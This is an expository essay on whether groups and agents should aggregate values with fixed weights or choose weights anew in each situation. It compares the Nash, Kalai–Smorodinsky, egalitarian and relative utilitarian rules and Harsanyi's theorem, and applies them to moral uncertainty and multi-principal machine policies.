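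This is a separate problem from the loss in A and B. Two people can agree to use the Nash rule and still disagree about its result, because the result depends on when they bargain. With fixed weights, the timing makes no difference to the expected result, and with the egalitarian rule, nobody expects to lose by bargaining earlier. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply to it, but the table shows that it isn't concave either.

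The egalitarian rule's survival doesn't support choosing new weights in each situation. Partners who equalise gains each day get 0.8 each, when they could have had 2. If they equalise expected gains once, over whole policies, they choose (2, 2), and equal fixed weights support everything they do from then on. But when A arises, the plan gives (4, 0), while the egalitarian rule applied afresh would give (0.8, 0.8). They therefore need some way of holding to the plan, whereas partners with fixed weights would choose (4, 0) again anyway.

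The rule can also be wasteful. In D it chooses (2, 2) although (4, 2) is available, because raising only the first partner's gain would make the gains unequal. Theorem 2 therefore has to use weak Pareto optimality. *A Reconsideration of Some Properties of Solutions for Two Dimensional Choice Problems* also characterises the egalitarian choice function, using superadditivity. This property is closely related to concavity and requires that solving two problems together leave nobody worse off than solving them separately.

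Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, found a similar division between the two rules. In their example, two researchers choose between a laboratory and a café, and how much each likes the two places depends on the weather. Consistency requires that if they would choose the same place in sun and in rain, they also choose it before they know the weather. When both average their utilities using the same probabilities, this condition leads to maximising the sum of utilities, given four milder ones: the rule always selects something, treats people alike, respects unanimous favourites and is continuous.

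To see why the rule that favours the worst-off person fails here, suppose the laboratory is worth 1 to each of them in any weather. The café is worth 4 to one and 0 to the other, and the weather determines which. Once the weather is known, the rule selects the laboratory, in sun or in rain. But if sun and rain are equally likely, the café is worth 2 to each in expectation, so the same rule selects the café in advance.

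Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos also considered people who have no probabilities and judge each place by the worst outcome it could bring them. The café is then worth 0 to both, and the worst-off rule selects the laboratory throughout. With this version of consistency, the same four conditions lead to the worst-off rule instead of the weighted sum. The argument for weighted sums therefore depends on people wanting larger expected utility. The definition of a value includes this, but it's a substantive assumption about anyone who mainly fears the worst case.

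### Ties and units

Theorem 1 doesn't imply that every fixed-weight rule is linear, because some ways of breaking ties can make the timing matter. For two people, Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions* that the rules that are both linear and weakly Pareto optimal are exactly the utilitarian ones with what they call "egalitarian tie-breaking".

Breaking ties by picking the most equal point can violate linearity. Suppose that with equal weights, the points from (4, 2) to (5, 1) tie in one menu and the points from (2, 4) to (3, 3) tie in another. The most equal points are (4, 2) and (3, 3), which average (3.5, 2.5). If the menus are equally likely and the group decides early, the points from (3, 3) to (4, 2) tie, and the most equal of these is (3, 3). Going a fixed share of the way along every tied stretch preserves linearity. For example, the midpoints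 of the two stretches average (3.5, 2.5), which is also the midpoint of the combined stretch.

Linearity also conflicts with a condition that Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky all imposed, that the result shouldn't depend on the units in which people measure their utilities. Fixed weights break this condition unless one person has all the weight. In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution*, Baris (2018) tried to keep both ideas by weakening linearity. Replacing independence of irrelevant alternatives with weak linearity in Nash's axioms gives *relative utilitarianism*, which adds up people's gains on a 0-to-1 scale like the one in *Gains from trade*, with 0 for no agreement.

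Baris reports that relative utilitarianism, unlike the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, is efficient ex ante when the group treats the bargaining problem as a lottery over future problems. This holds in the workshop if the partners scale their gains once, over whole policies, which gives them equal weights and (2, 2). If they rescale in each situation, the weights are 1:4 in A and 4:1 in B, as under the Nash rule, and every option on each frontier ties.

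If the option (1, 0.8) is added to A and (0.8, 1) to B, the rescaling leaves both partners worse off than they could be. In A the new option scores 1/4 + 0.8 = 1.05, while the ends of the menu score 1, so relative utilitarianism picks it, and it picks the matching option in B. Each partner then expects 0.9, although (2, 2) is still available. The Nash rule, applied in each situation, gives each partner about 1.27. Relative utilitarianism therefore counts as a fixed-weight rule only when the scale is the same across situations, for example because the partners set it once for the whole policy.

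Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, gives another reason for using relative utilitarianism. People choose a rule for a long random sequence of bargaining problems, and each person has an equal chance of taking any role in each problem. They do best in expectation with the plain sum of utilities. Among rules that don't depend on units, they do best with relative utilitarianism, but only if the problems come from a certain class of distributions. The altered workshop shows that this restriction matters, since the Nash rule, which doesn't depend on units either, does better there.

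In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2023) derives relative utilitarianism from the idea that an arbitrator should maximise expected utility. The arbitrator's preferences must be consistent within each menu but can differ from one menu to another, so the utility weights can change too. Myerson's linearity, by contrast, concerns consistency between menus.

### What Harsanyi's theorem assumes

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955 is the best-known argument for weighted sums. It assumes that each person ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function *u*ᵢ, and that the group does the same with a utility function *u*₀ of its own. If the group never ranks *x* below *y* when everyone likes *x* at least as much as *y*, then

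*u*₀(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + *b*

for some constant *b* and non-negative weights *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ.

When everyone is indifferent between two options, the group has to be indifferent too, so *u*₀ depends only on the individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries averages all the utilities, including *u*₀, in the same proportions, so *u*₀ must be a linear function of the individual utilities.

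A supporter of the Nash rule can reject the assumption about the group. Peitler gives the example of an arbitrator who has one indivisible item for two people. Under the Nash rule, the arbitrator should flip a coin rather than give the item directly to either person. But the expected utility of a coin flip is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. An arbitrator who maximises expected utility may be willing to flip the coin, but can't strictly prefer to. If the supporter thinks the coin is fairer, Harsanyi's theorem gives no reason to change that view, because it assumes that the group can't prefer the flip to both of its results.

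The policy argument uses only the partners' own preferences about policies, not any preferences of the group. If they choose a policy and no other would be better for both, all their choices under it maximize one weighted sum of their utilities. That sum averages over lotteries as the group's utility function does in Harsanyi's theorem, so the policy argument derives, up to ties, what Harsanyi assumed. A supporter of the Nash rule then has to explain why both partners should accept a plan that both expect to be worse.

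Harsanyi's theorem and the policy argument both rely on shared probabilities. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain that ex ante and ex post judgments of social welfare are compatible when everyone uses the same probabilities but conflict when people's beliefs differ. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos likewise found that no rule satisfies their conditions if consistency must hold even when people disagree about the chance of rain.

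### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real groups sometimes depart slightly from unanimity, for example because they settle for an option that is nearly the best. Nascimento (2026) showed in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that small departures have small effects on Harsanyi's conclusion. The paper relaxes unanimity so that the group may rank *x* below *y* even though everyone likes *x* at least as much, provided that *u*₀(*x*) is no more than ε below *u*₀(*y*). The group's utility then differs from some weighted sum by at most ε/2 at every option. If the group's utility runs from 0 to 100 and ε is 4, the error is at most 2.

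Conversely, if *u*₀ is always within ε/2 of a weighted sum with non-negative weights, the errors at two options differ by at most ε, so the group never goes against a unanimous ranking by more than ε. The units of *u*₀ matter, since a departure of 4 is small on a scale of 100 and large on a scale of 5. If ε is as large as the whole range of the group's utility, the bound does not guarantee that anyone has a positive weight.

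Nascimento relaxes only the unanimity condition and keeps the assumption that the group maximises expected utility exactly. The result therefore doesn't cover a group that strictly prefers the coin flip, however slightly.

The proof of Theorem 1 gives a bound that does cover such a group. Suppose that, whatever menus might arise and whatever their probabilities, no joint plan would give everyone over δ more than the rule's separate choices do. Then no average of refused switches gives everyone a gain of more than δ. By the same separation argument, there are fixed weights, summing to 1, under which the rule's choice from every menu scores within δ of the best option. For the Nash rule in A and B, δ is 0.75. With weights of 1/2 each, its choice scores 1.25 in each situation, and the best option scores 2.

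## The case for choosing weights anew in each situation

The weights of 1/2 in that calculation count a unit of gain for the first partner the same as a unit for the second. Supporters of bargaining rules ask what could justify this. A person's choices among lotteries determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. By watching the first partner choose, you could learn that going from 0 to 2 matters as much to that partner as going from 2 to 4, but not whether either step matters more than a step for the second partner.

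The weights therefore need a source outside the two utility functions. Bargaining rules use the menu and the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree. Both can differ between situations, so the implied weights can too. Supporters needn't regard this as inconsistent, because if there is no fact about how much one partner's gain is worth in units of the other's, changing the exchange rate doesn't contradict any such fact.

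### The Nash rule and its axioms

Nash derived his rule in 1950 from four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list in arguing for its use on moral questions. For two sides, they amount to this:

- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit or the zero point of either side's utility doesn't change which option the rule picks.
- **Pareto optimality.** The rule picks a Pareto optimal option.
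- **Symmetry.** If swapping the two sides leaves the menu and the disagreement point unchanged, both sides gain equally.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing options that the rule didn't pick doesn't change its choice.

Let the disagreement point be (*d*₁, *d*₂). If some option is better than disagreement for both sides, the only rule that meets all four conditions maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂)

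over the options that leave neither side worse off than disagreement. The proof is short.

1. Put the disagreement point at (0, 0), and let (*a*, *b*) be the option with the largest product. Measure value 1 in units of *a* and value 2 in units of *b*, so that this option becomes (1, 1).

2. In the new units, no option's coordinates sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that option and a large chance of (1, 1) would have a product above 1.

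3. The menu therefore lies inside the triangle of points whose coordinates are non-negative and sum to at most 2. If the whole triangle were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would require (1, 1).

4. Removing the points that aren't on the real menu leaves the choice at (1, 1), by independence of irrelevant alternatives. By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is (*a*, *b*).

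The sloping edge of the triangle corresponds to equal weights in the new units. In the original units these weights are 1/*a* and 1/*b*, as in the workshop example, and they depend on the menu because the new units do.

### Why the implied weights move

Menus A and B are the same menu in different units. Dividing the amounts of value 1 in A by 4 and multiplying the amounts of value 2 by 4 turns A's ends, (4, 0) and (0, 1), into B's ends, (1, 0) and (0, 4). The disagreement point stays at (0, 0). A scale-invariant rule that picks (*a*₁, *a*₂) in A must therefore pick (*a*₁/4, 4*a*₂) in B.

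If such a rule divides the day between the partners in A, it divides it in the same proportions in B, and only weights of 1:4 in A and 4:1 in B can support those choices. The rule could keep the same weights only by giving the same partner the whole day in both situations. It can't give each partner the day that suits them, because choosing (4, 0) in A commits it to (1, 0) in B. In general, multiplying the amounts of a value by some number divides that value's implied weight by the same number.

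A rule can require different weights in different menus even if it isn't scale invariant. The egalitarian rule depends on units, since it compares the sizes of two people's gains, but its choice of (0.8, 0.8) in both menus requires weights of 1:4 in A and 4:1 in B.

The weak point in the argument is that the materials really do differ between A and B, while scale invariance treats the difference as a mere change of units. The first partner can compare the 4 units available in A with the 1 unit available in B, because both are on that partner's own scale. The ex ante loss from bargaining separately depends only on comparisons of this kind. A supporter of scale invariance therefore has to explain why a bargain in A should ignore what each partner could have gained in B, and the lack of a common unit between the partners doesn't explain that. One possible reason is that the second partner gets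 nothing from (4, 0) if B never occurs, and a rule for a single meeting can't guarantee that it will.

### The disagreement point

The Nash rule gives a side more when it would do better without an agreement. Suppose the landlord would let the first partner use the workshop for a quarter of the day in A if the partners failed to agree. The disagreement point is then (1, 0), and the product (4*t* − 1)(1 − *t*) is largest at *t* = 5/8. The first partner's utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.375. The implied weights remain 1:4 because the frontier is straight. Every division on the frontier has the same weighted sum, so the disagreement point determines which one the rule chooses.

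When people bargain, there is often a settled answer to what happens if they don't reach a deal. *Gains from trade* gives the example of traders who would go home with their own goods. When the values belong to one agent, it's less clear what disagreement would mean. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider several possible disagreement outcomes, including the worst available amount of each value, a lottery over which value gets its way, and doing nothing. They find none of them uniquely compelling, and each can lead to a different compromise.

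Vaniver raised a moral worry in the comments on *A fungibility theorem*. If disagreement means that everybody dies, the weights will depend on how willing each person is to let that happen rather than give way. The rule would reward people for being willing to cause disaster, which few people would accept as a measure of how much someone's interests should count.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

The Nash rule can leave someone worse off when the menu improves in their favour. Suppose the workshop menu consists of (4, 0), (3, 3), (0, 4) and lotteries over them, with disagreement at (0, 0). The Nash rule picks (3, 3). If (4, 2.8) also becomes available, the most the second partner can get, for any given amount to the first, is at least as large as before. But the Nash rule now picks (4, 2.8), so the second partner loses 0.2.

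Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition that forbids this. If one side's best possible result stays the same and the other side can get at least as much alongside every amount for the first, the other side must not lose. They kept the other three conditions. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the most that each side could get from an option that leaves neither worse off than disagreement. Their rule picks the Pareto optimal option at which

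(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂).

In the example, each partner could get at most 4, so both receive the same amount, 3 before the change and about 3.08 after it. The fractions have no units, so the rule is scale invariant. In A and B, its implied weights change just as they do under the Nash rule.

Under the rule, options that nobody chooses can also affect the bargain, because they can change *b*₁ or *b*₂. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention Luce and Raiffa's suggestion that a person's highest attainable utility sets a "level of aspiration", and that changing it might reasonably change the bargain.

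### Relative utilitarianism in each menu

A rule can add utilities and still be scale invariant if it first gives them a common scale. Relative utilitarianism does this with its scale from 0 to 1. In the original units, each value's weight is

*w*ᵢ = 1/(best amount of value *i* − worst amount of value *i*).

The two utilities have ranges of 4 and 1 in situation A and 1 and 4 in situation B, so rescaling in each situation gives weights of 1:4 in A and 4:1 in B. The weights are known before anyone picks an option, so the weighted sum helps determine the choice, but the weights still depend on which options are available.

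They can also change when someone adds an option that nobody would take. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who must choose between grant applications but is unsure whether only humans matter morally or all sentient creatures do. One application proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals to study migraine, and both views rank at least one other application above it. The table adds the relative utilitarian totals for someone who gives the two views equal credence.

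| Application | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter | Total without the rat study | Total with the rat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.86 |
| Vegan leaflets | 20 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disease eradication | 15 | 9 | 1.40 | 1.83 |
| Rat study | −50 | 0 | – | 0.00 |

Disease eradication wins without the rat study. Adding the rat study widens the first view's range from 10 to 70, so that view's differences between the other applications count for less, and cash transfers win instead. The Nash rule also switches from disease eradication to cash transfers if the disagreement point is the worst available result for each view.

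Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should ignore the rat study, and they point out that both rules can avoid the problem by considering only Pareto optimal options when setting the scale or the disagreement point. Another remedy is to scale each view over all the options that could ever arise. But this gives every menu the same weights, so it's a way of finding fixed weights.

### Wei Dai's objection that the weights are redundant

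Wei Dai's argument from changing menus applies to all these rules, since each can pick a Pareto optimal option from every menu without always maximizing the same weighted sum. In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, he added that the weights might be useless even within one menu.

Suppose the partners want a machine to carry out the Nash rule. They could give it both utility functions and have it apply the rule directly. Or they could compute the frontier, find the Nash point, read the weights off the slope there, and have the machine maximize the weighted sum to find the same option again. Wei Dai asked why anyone would choose this roundabout method. It can even fail in menu A, where weights of 1:4 leave every option tied, so the machine might return (4, 0) instead of (2, 0.5).

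Wei Dai thought the key question was whether the weights should depend on the shape of the frontier. If they should, the agent has to optimise before it can choose them, which is a separate problem from how hard the frontier is to compute. He also said he couldn't write down his values as functions, so he couldn't add them up even with suitable weights. His ordinary way of making decisions might be badly optimised, but it might also take account of things the theorem leaves out. Nisan agreed that sticking with it was a reasonable default, except where someone knows how it goes wrong.

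Vaniver replied that the theorem shows only that people *can* find weights for a solution they accept. Wei Dai had no serious objection to this, because he was disputing the claim that people *should* use such weights. Vaniver also argued that weights inferred from a person's past choices might improve later ones, by analogy with early work on statistical prediction. Researchers there fitted a linear formula to an expert's judgments, and the formula did better than the expert on new cases because it left out the expert's mistakes and off days. This answers the charge of redundancy where the right weights carry over to new cases, but supporters of bargaining rules deny that they generally do.

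Nisan's main reply was that a procedure without fixed weights isn't Pareto optimal when judged together with a prior. This is true for A and B but slightly too strong in general, because bargaining late over A and D was Pareto optimal ex ante. Wei Dai answered that one could apply the bargaining rule to the prior itself, before learning the menu. The result would be Pareto optimal ex ante, but different priors would still lead to different weights.

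The workshop example shows what he meant. Let *q* be the probability of A, and suppose the partners apply the Nash rule once to whole policies. If *q* is between 0.2 and 0.8, each partner gets the workshop when the materials suit them, and the implied ratio of the second partner's weight to the first's is *q*/(1 − *q*). This ratio is 1 when the situations are equally likely and 3 when *q* is 0.75. If *q* is 0.9, the second partner would rarely get a turn under that plan, so the rule also gives them about 28% of the day in A. Only weights of 1:4 (first partner to second) support this revised plan. When *q* is 0.1, the weights are 4:1.

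For any one prior, the partners' choices maximise a fixed weighted sum, as Nisan said, but no single sum reproduces the procedure for all priors, as Wei Dai said. Nisan's argument can therefore rule out the pattern of choices that comes from bargaining separately in A and B. Nisan and Wei Dai agreed that a policy can maximise a sum that nobody computes, so the argument can't require anyone to decide by adding up weighted values.

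### The same dispute about moral uncertainty

Philosophers have a similar debate about how to act when one is unsure which moral theory is true. The most popular answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under each theory, multiplying each score by one's credence in that theory, and adding up the results. The sum makes sense only if the theories' scores have a common unit, and critics doubt that utilitarianism and a theory of absolute prohibitions, for example, have one.

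Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine the alternative of letting the theories bargain as if they were people. They use a version of the Nash rule in which the agent maximises the product of the terms (*u*ᵢ − *d*ᵢ)^*p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the agent's credence in theory *i*. Theories with higher credence have more influence, and the units still don't matter.

One attraction of choosing weights anew is that a theory can't dominate the decision merely by assigning enormous numbers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects don't feel anything. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive, so even a tiny credence that they suffer could make their suffering dominate an expected total. Under the Nash rule, multiplying all of one theory's numbers by a billion doesn't change which option is chosen. The protection isn't complete, because with some disagreement points a theory with very little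 credence can still determine the choice.

Another attraction is compromise. Suppose someone is deciding how to divide a donation between poverty relief and animal welfare, and each theory's score rises in proportion to the money its cause receives. Maximizing a weighted sum of the scores nearly always means giving everything to one cause, while the Nash rule can favor a split. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the rule rates a suitably weighted coin toss for the whole amount just as highly, since the expected scores are the same. People who want to split their donations usually wouldn't accept the coin toss, so the rule doesn't quite capture what they want.

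The most serious problem they find is about what counts as one decision. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help local homeless people. She gives equal credence to a total utilitarian theory and a common-sense theory, which score her four possible plans as follows.

| Plan | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
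|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, with the worst available result as the disagreement point, she should toss a fair coin each time under the Nash rule. The expected score is then 0 on both theories. If she bargains once over the four plans, she lets the two die and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. This plan scores 9 on both theories because it follows each theory on the choice where that theory has more at stake. With equal fixed weights, she would reach the same plan whether she made the choices separately or together, because the utilitarian theory favors killing by 1 point and the donation by 19, while the common-sense theory opposes killing by 19 and the donation by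 1.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds, after Savage's distinction between a simplified decision problem and the full one. Nobody can bargain over a plan for their entire life, so a usable theory should give much the same answer for many ways of dividing life into smaller problems, but the Nash rule doesn't. In this draft, they tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. The milder conclusion in the published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, is that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

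Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a bargaining approach they call the Moral Marketplace Theory. Each moral theory receives a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in it. If no bargain is reached, each share is spent as its theory recommends, an outcome called the disagreement point. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory that reverses the ratio. If the theories' scores are comparable, maximising expected choiceworthiness sends all her money to deworming. In the marketplace, she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, because no other split is better according to both theories.

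Bargaining leads to a trade when both theories can gain. In another example, Jane gives equal credence to a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If half her money goes to each theory's preferred charity, the effects cancel. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria prevention. The theories' scores are 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*. Both scores are 0 without a deal. The Nash rule, which here maximises the product of the scores, gives everything to malaria prevention, where both are 3. Multiplying the second theory's scores by ten doesn't change this result, but maximising an unweighted sum of the rescaled scores would send all the money to contraception.

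For choices that can't be divided, each theory gets a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the agent's credence in it, and deals between theories are allowed before the draw. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that if the outcome still depends on chance after these deals, the agent might take the option most likely to win.

Their reply to the small-worlds problem is that Jenny should bargain over the plans she can decide on now. They call this "decisionism". She can easily decide on any of the four plans, so she should bargain over all four, which gives the result where each theory gets 9. She can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of her life, so she doesn't have to bargain over one.

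This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the size of the problem is arbitrary, but it gives up much of the case for re-choosing weights. The workshop partners can easily decide today what to do in both A and B, so under decisionism they should bargain over the policy and agree on (2, 2). Bargaining afresh remains appropriate only where the agent couldn't have made a plan. The answer also makes moral trade-offs depend on planning ability, since two people with the same credences could choose differently if one can keep more contingencies in mind.

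### Armstrong's proposal to merge utility functions

Armstrong drew a different conclusion from the lack of a common unit. In *Gains from trade*, he proposed that two agents who are likely to meet again should put their utility functions on a common scale and both maximise the sum. Each agent offers the other influence over all its later decisions, which Armstrong thought especially worthwhile when neither knows how often they will meet or in what circumstances.

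Armstrong scaled each agent's utility by what influence over the other agent is worth to it. An agent's utility is 0 if they make no deal and 1 if it has complete control over the other's decisions. In his example, a galactic republic meets a slug that has one leaf. The republic could gain at most the leaf, while the slug could gain a galaxy, yet the scaling counts each of these gains as 1. A leaf therefore counts for far more when the republic gains it than when the slug does. Armstrong wanted the weights to reflect power in this way.

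He compared his rule with Kalai–Smorodinsky, which on this scale gives both sides the largest equal amount, *h*. If merging gives them *x* and *y*, then *x* + *y* is at least 2*h*, because merging maximises the sum. An agent that is equally likely to be on either side can therefore expect at least as much from merging as from Kalai–Smorodinsky. A commenter objected that *x* and *y* may come from situations with different scales, in which case adding them proves nothing.

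The workshop supports this objection. If the partners set a new scale in each situation, all the options on the frontier tie, so the partners gain nothing from merging compared with an equal split. They gain only if they keep one scale for both situations. Armstrong replied that a proper argument would need probabilities for which agents one might meet and what they value, which he hadn't worked out.

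Wei Dai tested the scale on two people, Alice and Bob, who each own one unit of a resource. Alice values every unit equally. Bob values extra resources at only a ninth of the usual rate, and he doesn't want more than 1.9 units in total. Complete control would therefore add only 0.1 to his utility, so the scaling multiplies his utility by ten. Even his extra resources then count for more than Alice's, and he ends up with 1.9 units while she keeps 0.1.

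In Wei Dai's other example, two people value each additional unit of resources the same however much they already have, and one owns slightly more. The one who owns more gets everything, and a small change in what they own would reverse the result. Another commenter added that one of them might then refuse a gift that benefited both if it made the other the richer of the two.

Armstrong accepted these results but thought they depended on unusually simple utility functions. He was also willing to let merging leave someone worse off than no deal, for example at (1/2, −1/4), because he thought the chance of being on the winning side made up for the risk. Wei Dai pointed out that the chance doesn't always make up for it. Someone who expects to meet either a slightly richer person or a nearly penniless one, with equal probability, risks losing everything for the chance of a tiny gain.

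Armstrong's proposal uses much the same information as the bargaining rules, since the scale depends on what the parties could get and on what happens without a deal. But under his proposal, the parties keep the scale once they have set it. He left open what happens when several agents meet at different times and rescale at each meeting, and he thought the most important question for further work was whether the order of the meetings would affect the result.

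## Which beliefs the weights should rest on

The probabilities Armstrong leaves out are also missing from the fixed-weight view in general. An agent that already has its weights can mostly ignore the prior, because its best option in each situation depends only on the weights and the available options. But an agent still choosing its weights has to compare what the new weights would yield with what it gets now, and that comparison depends on how likely each situation is.

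### How the prior limits the choice of weights

Suppose the workshop partners currently use the Nash rule afresh each day, which gives them (2, 0.5) in A and (0.5, 2) in B. Equal weights are better for both of them when A and B are equally likely. If A has a probability of 0.9, bargaining in each situation yields

0.9 × (2, 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.5, 2) = (1.85, 0.65),

while equal weights yield

0.9 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 4) = (3.6, 0.4).

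The change now makes the second partner worse off. Equal weights give this partner half a unit less in A, which nearly always happens, and two units more in B, which rarely happens.

If *q* is the probability of A, bargaining yields (0.5 + 1.5*q*, 2 − 1.5*q*) and equal weights yield (4*q*, 4 − 4*q*). The first partner does better under equal weights when *q* is above 0.2 and the second when *q* is below 0.8, so both do better only when *q* is between 0.2 and 0.8.

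Most other weights don't help when *q* is 0.9. Ratios between 1:4 and 4:1 lead to the same choices as equal weights, and ratios outside that range leave one partner with nothing.

Weights of exactly 1:4 do help, because the partners can plan a lottery among the tied options in A. If the second partner gets the day with probability *s* in A and always in B, the plan yields (3.6(1 − *s*), 0.4 + 0.9*s*). Both partners do better than under bargaining when *s* is between about 0.28 and 0.49. With *s* at one third, for example, they get (2.4, 0.7).

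| Probability of A | Bargaining in each situation | Equal weights | Weights that are better than bargaining for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (1.55, 0.95) | (2.8, 1.2) | Any ratio between 1:4 and 4:1 |
| 0.9 | (1.85, 0.65) | (3.6, 0.4) | Only 1:4, with *s* between about 0.28 and 0.49 |
| 0.99 | (1.985, 0.515) | (3.96, 0.04) | Only 1:4, with *s* between about 0.48 and 0.50 |

The room for improvement shrinks as A becomes more likely. When A is certain, no improvement is possible, because (2, 0.5) is already Pareto optimal in A and there is no other situation to trade against.

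The table also shows an exception to the claim that the prior stops mattering once the agent has its weights. Under weights of 1:4, the way to break the tie still depends on the prior. A lottery that gives the second partner one third of the days in A is good enough when *q* is 0.9, but when *q* is 0.99 it yields only 0.37 for value 2, well below the 0.515 from bargaining.

### Old beliefs and current beliefs

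Wei Dai and other commenters pressed Nisan on this dependence. Nisan then added a note to *A fungibility theorem*, conceding that a person's beliefs strongly affect which utility functions would improve on their present policy. A policy may look like an improvement under the person's current beliefs but not under their earlier ones, and Nisan left open which beliefs to judge it by.

Suppose the partners thought yesterday that A and B were equally likely, and this morning a letter from their supplier raised the probability of A to 0.9. Under yesterday's beliefs, they should adopt equal weights. Under today's, the second partner would rather keep bargaining than accept equal weights, and only weights of 1:4 with a lottery are better for both partners than continued bargaining.

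There is a good argument for using the old beliefs if the partners could have agreed on weights before the letter came. Suppose they knew the letter would move the probability of A to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. If they wait for the letter and then choose weights that suit it, they get (2.4, 0.7) after one letter and (0.7, 2.4) after the other, so each expects 1.55. If they settle on equal weights beforehand, each expects 2. By waiting, they are still choosing new weights for each situation, since the letter is one more thing they might learn, and they lose for the same reason as before.

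The argument is much weaker for partners who first think of fixed weights after reading the letter. Nisan had offered the reader more of everything the reader values, but equal weights would leave the second partner 0.25 worse off by the only beliefs anyone now holds. Recommending them anyway would require a reason to act on a plan the partners would have made but didn't.

One commenter suggested starting with a prior over all possible priors. An agent that doesn't know which prior to use can average them and judge policies by the result. For example, if the partners give equal credence to a prior on which A has probability 0.5 and one on which it has probability 0.9, the average is 0.7, and equal weights are better for both partners than bargaining. Averaging works because a policy's expected yields are linear in the probabilities. The commenter added that the agent should remember its utility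 function as a weighted sum of its values while it updates the prior it has chosen.

This deals with doubt about which prior is right, but the question of timing remains. The letter would also change the partners' credences in the two priors, so they would still have to decide whether to average with yesterday's credences or today's. One comment in the same exchange concluded that if we don't know which beliefs to use, we can hardly say that someone "should" switch to either policy. Another pointed out that the weights can depend on what the agent thinks the world is like, so they aren't "a pure representation of values". That seems right for weights that an agent picks because they improve on its present policy, but it doesn't apply to an agent that already knows how much each value should count.

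### When the parties have different priors

So far, the partners have agreed about the probabilities. If they disagree, there may be no single prior for judging a policy, but each can still judge it by their own. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

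Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. In effect, they are betting the cake on its colour.

No fixed-weight rule can reproduce this policy. Let *r* be Alice's weight and 1 − *r* Bob's. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if *r* is below 1/3, splits it if *r* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if *r* is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, giving Bob the whole cake ties with splitting it, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie. But Alice then never gets more than half the cake, so her expected utility is at most 20. The same limit applies to Bob at 2/3.

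Andrew Critch had derived the general rule for such cases in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*. It follows from the argument we used earlier to go from whole policies to single situations. Let the history *h* be everything the machine has observed so far. Let *P*₁(*h*) and *P*₂(*h*) be the probabilities that the two parties assigned to *h* in advance, and let *u*₁(*h*) and *u*₂(*h*) be the utilities that each party, by its own beliefs, expects from what the policy does after *h*.

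1. The fungibility theorem still applies to whole policies. It needs each party's expected utility to average when the machine randomises between policies, and this holds whatever that party believes. So a Pareto optimal policy maximises *w*₁ times the first party's expected utility plus *w*₂ times the second's, for some starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂.

2. If the machine makes one choice after its observations, this total is the sum, over all the possible histories, of

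   *w*₁*P*₁(*h*)*u*₁(*h*) + *w*₂*P*₂(*h*)*u*₂(*h*).

3. The choice after *h* affects only the term for *h*, so the machine maximises each term separately. In doing so it gives party *i* an effective weight of *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*h*), the starting weight times the probability that the party gave to *h*.

When the parties share a prior, *P*₁(*h*) and *P*₂(*h*) cancel out, so the weights stay fixed. When their priors differ, the ratio of their effective weights can change with each observation. If the parties start with equal weights, and one gave the machine's first observation a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.3, their effective weights become 3:1. If they gave the next observation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, respectively, the ratio returns to 1:1.

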